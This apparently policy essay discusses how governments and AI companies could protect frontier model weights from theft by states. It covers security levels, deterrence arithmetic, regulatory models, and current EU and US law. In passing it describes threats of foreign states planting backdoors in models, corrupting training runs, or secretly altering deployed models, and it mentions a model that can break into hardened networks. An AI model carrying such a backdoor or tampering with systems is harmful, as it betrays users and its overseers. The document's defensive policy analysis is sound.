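Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, describes an extreme case in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model to use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Nevo adds that a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't falls behind them.

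Companies have their own reasons to protect such valuable property. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic's security team in 2022, thought these might be enough to reach SL3, or SL4 at some companies. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which he did not expect any company to spend unprompted. The security reviews of December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

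### What only a government has

An AI company sees, at best, the attacks on its own network. An intelligence service may know which foreign unit has orders to steal a model and how many people are working on the theft. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study based partly on 17 interviews, reports one industry expert's complaint that the government mostly passes on short-lived technical data that companies can get for themselves. Executives deciding how much to spend on security need to know whether a state is targeting their company and how badly it wants the model.

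Intelligence about state attackers is usually classified. A government can give a few of an AI company's employees security clearances and secure rooms to read it in, but they may then be unable to tell the engineers who have to fix the problem. It can also write a version that leaves out the sources, which more people could use, but this may be too vague to act on.

Governments also employ some of the best attackers. Private testers typically spend two or three months on a client, whereas a team from the US cybersecurity agency CISA spent about eight months simulating a foreign state's attack on a federal agency's network. Some government teams can copy techniques known only from classified reports.

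Only a government can threaten a foreign state with sanctions or other retaliation. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rate possible improvements to AI security. They rated a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important, but it was not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also took account of how hard each improvement would be. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from several of the recommendations, though deterrence is not one of its services.

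The first section's inequality can include retaliation. A state attacks when

*p* × *G* > *C* + *r* × *S*

where *r* is the chance that the victim's government identifies and punishes the attacker, and *S* is what the punishment costs. In the earlier example, an attempt had an expected gain of $20 million and cost $4 million. If the government punishes one attempt in ten, a punishment worth more than $160 million is enough to deter the attack, which is small by the standards of trade sanctions. If it punishes one in a thousand, the punishment has to exceed $16 billion. Deterrence therefore depends on detection, and a spy who is never noticed has nothing to fear from it.

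Even a detected theft can be hard to punish. Gekker and colleagues think the US government usually works out who was behind a major attack but struggles to prove it in public. They suggest a detailed secret policy and a short, deliberately vaguer public warning. The warning could backfire by showing attackers which targets are valuable and poorly guarded. No American office is currently responsible for writing either document.

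### A national sprint towards SL5

Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate a programme lasting two to three years. He mostly lists tasks for government agencies, so the last column of this table is partly an inference.

| Area | Government | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Share the NSA's methods for auditing code, and fund tools that rewrite insecure programs or prove that they behave as intended | Apply them to codebases that can run to billions of lines |
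| Hardware | Fund tamper-resistant chips, release some anti-tamper technology it now keeps to itself, and perhaps stockpile key parts | Help develop the technology and build it into products |
| Staff | Develop faster vetting, and change employment law if necessary | Restrict access to the weights, and report threats and suspicious approaches |
| Buildings | Test a small secure data centre, then build and own full-sized ones | Help to design and run them |
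| Operations | Attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, break-ins and insiders' passwords, and collect intelligence on threats | Fix critical weaknesses quickly |

The full-sized data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo gives no figure for the rest of the programme. The pilot sites would run finished models but not train them from scratch, and could take in a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. They look like the best place to start, because they would show what it costs to run models securely before anyone paid for the full-sized centres.

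Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 without having to use it immediately. Companies could carry on as they are until a model became important enough to need the protection, and the government could then require it, pay for it or leave the choice to them. He argues that developing this option does not in itself slow AI progress. That is true of research and vetting rules, but a finished data centre costs nearly as much whether or not it is used. Companies would also have to switch to SL5 before a model was stolen, because nobody can undo a theft.

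The programme would involve more than a dozen government bodies. Mitch and colleagues' interviewees were already confused by how many agencies deal with AI companies, and the RAND study recommends a single lead agency. An AI company that suspected a spy on its staff would then know whom to call.

### Lessons from nuclear plants, chemical sites and hospitals

Governments that decide to require better security can learn from industries that already have security rules. Mitch and colleagues compared American rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, the electricity grid, card payments and government contractors. They found four elements essential: a body with the authority and staff to run the system, clear requirements, independent checks, and penalties.

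Congress let the law on chemical-site security expire in 2023, so CISA could no longer enforce it. The health department kept its authority, but its number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while reported breaches rose sharply. At one point it had as few as 60 investigators for more than a million organisations.

Requirements can prescribe a method or only a result. A prescribed method is easier to check, but people may follow it without thinking about security. The security rules for chemical sites set 18 goals, such as deterring theft, and let each site choose how to meet them, which suited an industry whose sites vary widely. But officials didn't update the cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and AI security changes too fast for guidance to go that long without an update.

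The evidence on compliance checks is the most relevant to AI. At first, the health department relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic protections for electronic records. The Pentagon also trusted its contractors' own statements until audits in 2019 found that some didn't require a second factor at login. Anthropic's risk reports are also self-assessments.

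Penalties work best when a company can't pay them and carry on. A nuclear operator, for example, can lose the licence it needs to run its plant. Electricity companies had voluntary standards for decades, which some ignored until Congress made them enforceable in 2005, after a huge blackout.

Mitch and colleagues suggest four approaches for AI and rate them as follows.

| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
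| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory standards set by law | High | High | High |
| Security as a condition for selling to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

Even the strictest approach would aim for about SL3 to SL4, so "high" here means less than SL5. In the study's worked example, a company would have to report a serious security incident within 72 hours and let government hackers test its defences. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2% of annual revenue.

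For a company with $30 billion in revenue, that limit is $600 million. If its budget were also $30 billion and Ladish's guess were right, SL5 would cost it $10 billion a year, so breaking a rule that required SL5 would be cheaper than obeying it if this fine were the only penalty. The example also lets the regulator halt training, which is a far stronger threat.

Frontier AI developers, unlike health care providers, are few enough for inspectors to visit them all. But a state's theft of a model may never come to light, whereas patients and journalists find out about many hospital breaches. A regulator that counted incidents might therefore conclude that its rules were working when they had failed. It would learn more by staging its own attacks to test the companies' defences.

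### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for a model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can meet this duty. A developer that signs the code must set a "security goal" naming the attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The goal must take account of what the developer's models can do now and may soon be able to do, and the developer must put in place protections that meet it.

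In effect, this legally requires developers to have a threat model but lets them write it themselves. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as a minimum. The final code sets no level, and how far it covers attacks by states depends on how "expected" is interpreted. Anthropic signed the code and clearly expects states to want its weights, yet it excludes states that use new chains of zero-days from its scope. If the EU's regulators accept that exclusion, the code will add little to what companies already say voluntarily.

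Companies that sign the code must report a serious breach, including the theft of model weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show that its security is adequate. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American federal law sets no general minimum for the security of model weights. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not specify which attackers they must stop. California is still implementing it, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect the state's choices to influence AI rules elsewhere (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

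Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that President Trump created a voluntary framework in June 2026 for developers to work with federal agencies on national-security assessments. Mills also reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic that month that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. An export licence controls whom a company may send its model weights to, not how well the company protects them from theft.

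*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House has since set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Putting an intelligence chief in charge might make it easier to share secrets with companies. The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Safety auditors may look mainly at what a model does, so the order will help prevent theft only if the audits also cover security.

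### Three bills in Congress

Congress has three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which would evaluate advanced models and could help block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

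A regulator could use some of these powers to make developers protect model weights, though none of them directly requires it. Under MONITOR, it might refuse to approve a model whose developer could not prevent theft of the weights, and SAFE AI's evaluators might notice poor security from the inside. But approval at release would come after the weights could already have been stolen, and it would not cover a model that is never released, such as Anthropic's Model 2. A duty meant to stop states from stealing weights would therefore have to apply before training begins.

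### Secrecy and state control

A government that vets the researchers, guards the building and owns the data centre is in a good position to take over the model. It could use the model to spy on its own citizens or to keep itself in power. The secrecy that keeps out foreign spies would also keep out journalists, courts and most legislators. Ladish also fears a state monopoly on powerful AI, but he sees no way to reach SL5 without the government.

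Most of Nevo's programme does not require such control, since a government can pass on warnings, test defences and pay for research without being able to run anyone's model. The main difficulty is the government-owned data centres, which could give it that ability. As a safeguard, the government could guard the building while the company held the key to the encrypted weights, so that neither could use the model alone. This would not stop a government willing to break the law, but it would make a quiet takeover harder.

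Governments are also poor at keeping secrets. Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US office that handled background checks, which ask about debts, relationships and foreign contacts. Ladish notes that the thieves could identify CIA officers posing as diplomats, because the officers' names were missing from the files. A central file on AI researchers would be just as useful to a foreign recruiter, so a vetting programme should collect little data and delete it early.

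### Slower research

Strict rules take time and money to follow, and Mitch and colleagues warn that such rules could shut out small companies or help foreign competitors that don't face them. Vetting staff could be especially burdensome. Thiergart said in 2025 that American security clearances took too long for the AI industry, and that many of its technical staff were foreigners whom companies could not replace. A rule that only citizens may work on the best models might help China's AI industry more than the theft of a model would.

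If the rules apply to every American developer, none of them loses ground to another by complying, which removes one of the companies' main reasons for holding back on security, though they could still lose ground to foreign competitors. Suppose the rules slow American research by 10%, or 1.2 months a year, and a theft would wipe out an eight-month lead. Judged only by their effect on that lead, the rules are worth having if they cut the annual chance of theft by more than 15 percentage points. This calculation overstates the value of the rules if the thief can't build on what it has stolen, and understates it if the same state would steal the next model as well.

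Thiergart proposes rewarding companies for reaching higher security levels, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. Faster building approval could make up for some of the time a company loses to security checks.

### "Nothing stops a determined state"

Some security engineers doubt that any company could protect a file in daily use from a leading intelligence service for even two years. They expect companies to reject the measures that might work, such as complete isolation, because they would nearly shut the business down. Companies would then adopt something weaker and call it SL5. These engineers think the money would be better spent preparing for a world in which the model has already leaked. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen some weights.

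A defence can be worth its cost even if it won't hold indefinitely, and the doubters may well be right that none will. RAND's classes of attacker allow a rough estimate of the benefit. A hundred OC4 operations at $10 million each cost the same as one OC5 operation at $1 billion. If better security forces a state to use OC5 operations, a budget that covered a hundred attempts now covers one, and countries that can't mount such an operation are excluded. Gekker and colleagues similarly think deterrence is worthwhile even if it only makes attacks rarer and less severe.

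Delaying theft also has value, because a model stolen late enough will be out of date. Thiergart similarly argued that security would allow time to find better solutions, and that companies could at least make attacks much more expensive. Preparing for a leak is also sensible. A company that expects to lose its model eventually will want the extra months to fix software flaws that the model could exploit.

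The warning about weak substitutes is harder to answer, because a company with a false SL5 certificate might put its most dangerous model on a system that can't protect it, and be worse off than a company that knew the limits of its security. This risk is a strong argument for having government red teams test the system before anyone relies on it.

### If rivals are only months behind

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and IAPS estimates that they are seven to eight months behind the leading American developers. Spending tens of billions of dollars to keep a model secret for eight months seems a poor use of money if anyone will soon be able to download an equally good one.

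An eight-month gap can matter a great deal when a model can break into a hardened network for $168, because software makers can use that time to fix the flaws it finds. The gap might be wider if Chinese companies had not trained on American models' answers, so its present size doesn't show how quickly they would catch up without doing so.

Thiergart replies that sabotage becomes more tempting as the gap between rivals narrows. When AI does most of the research, a project that loses a few weeks to sabotage might never catch up. An equally good open model would not help a company if an intruder had corrupted its training run, or if its customers were using a secretly altered model. It also would not protect customers' conversations.

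The objection is strongest for older models. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, a company gains little from keeping its old weights secret, though it still has to make sure nobody alters the copies its customers use. It could then move its most expensive protection to its newest model and unpublished research.
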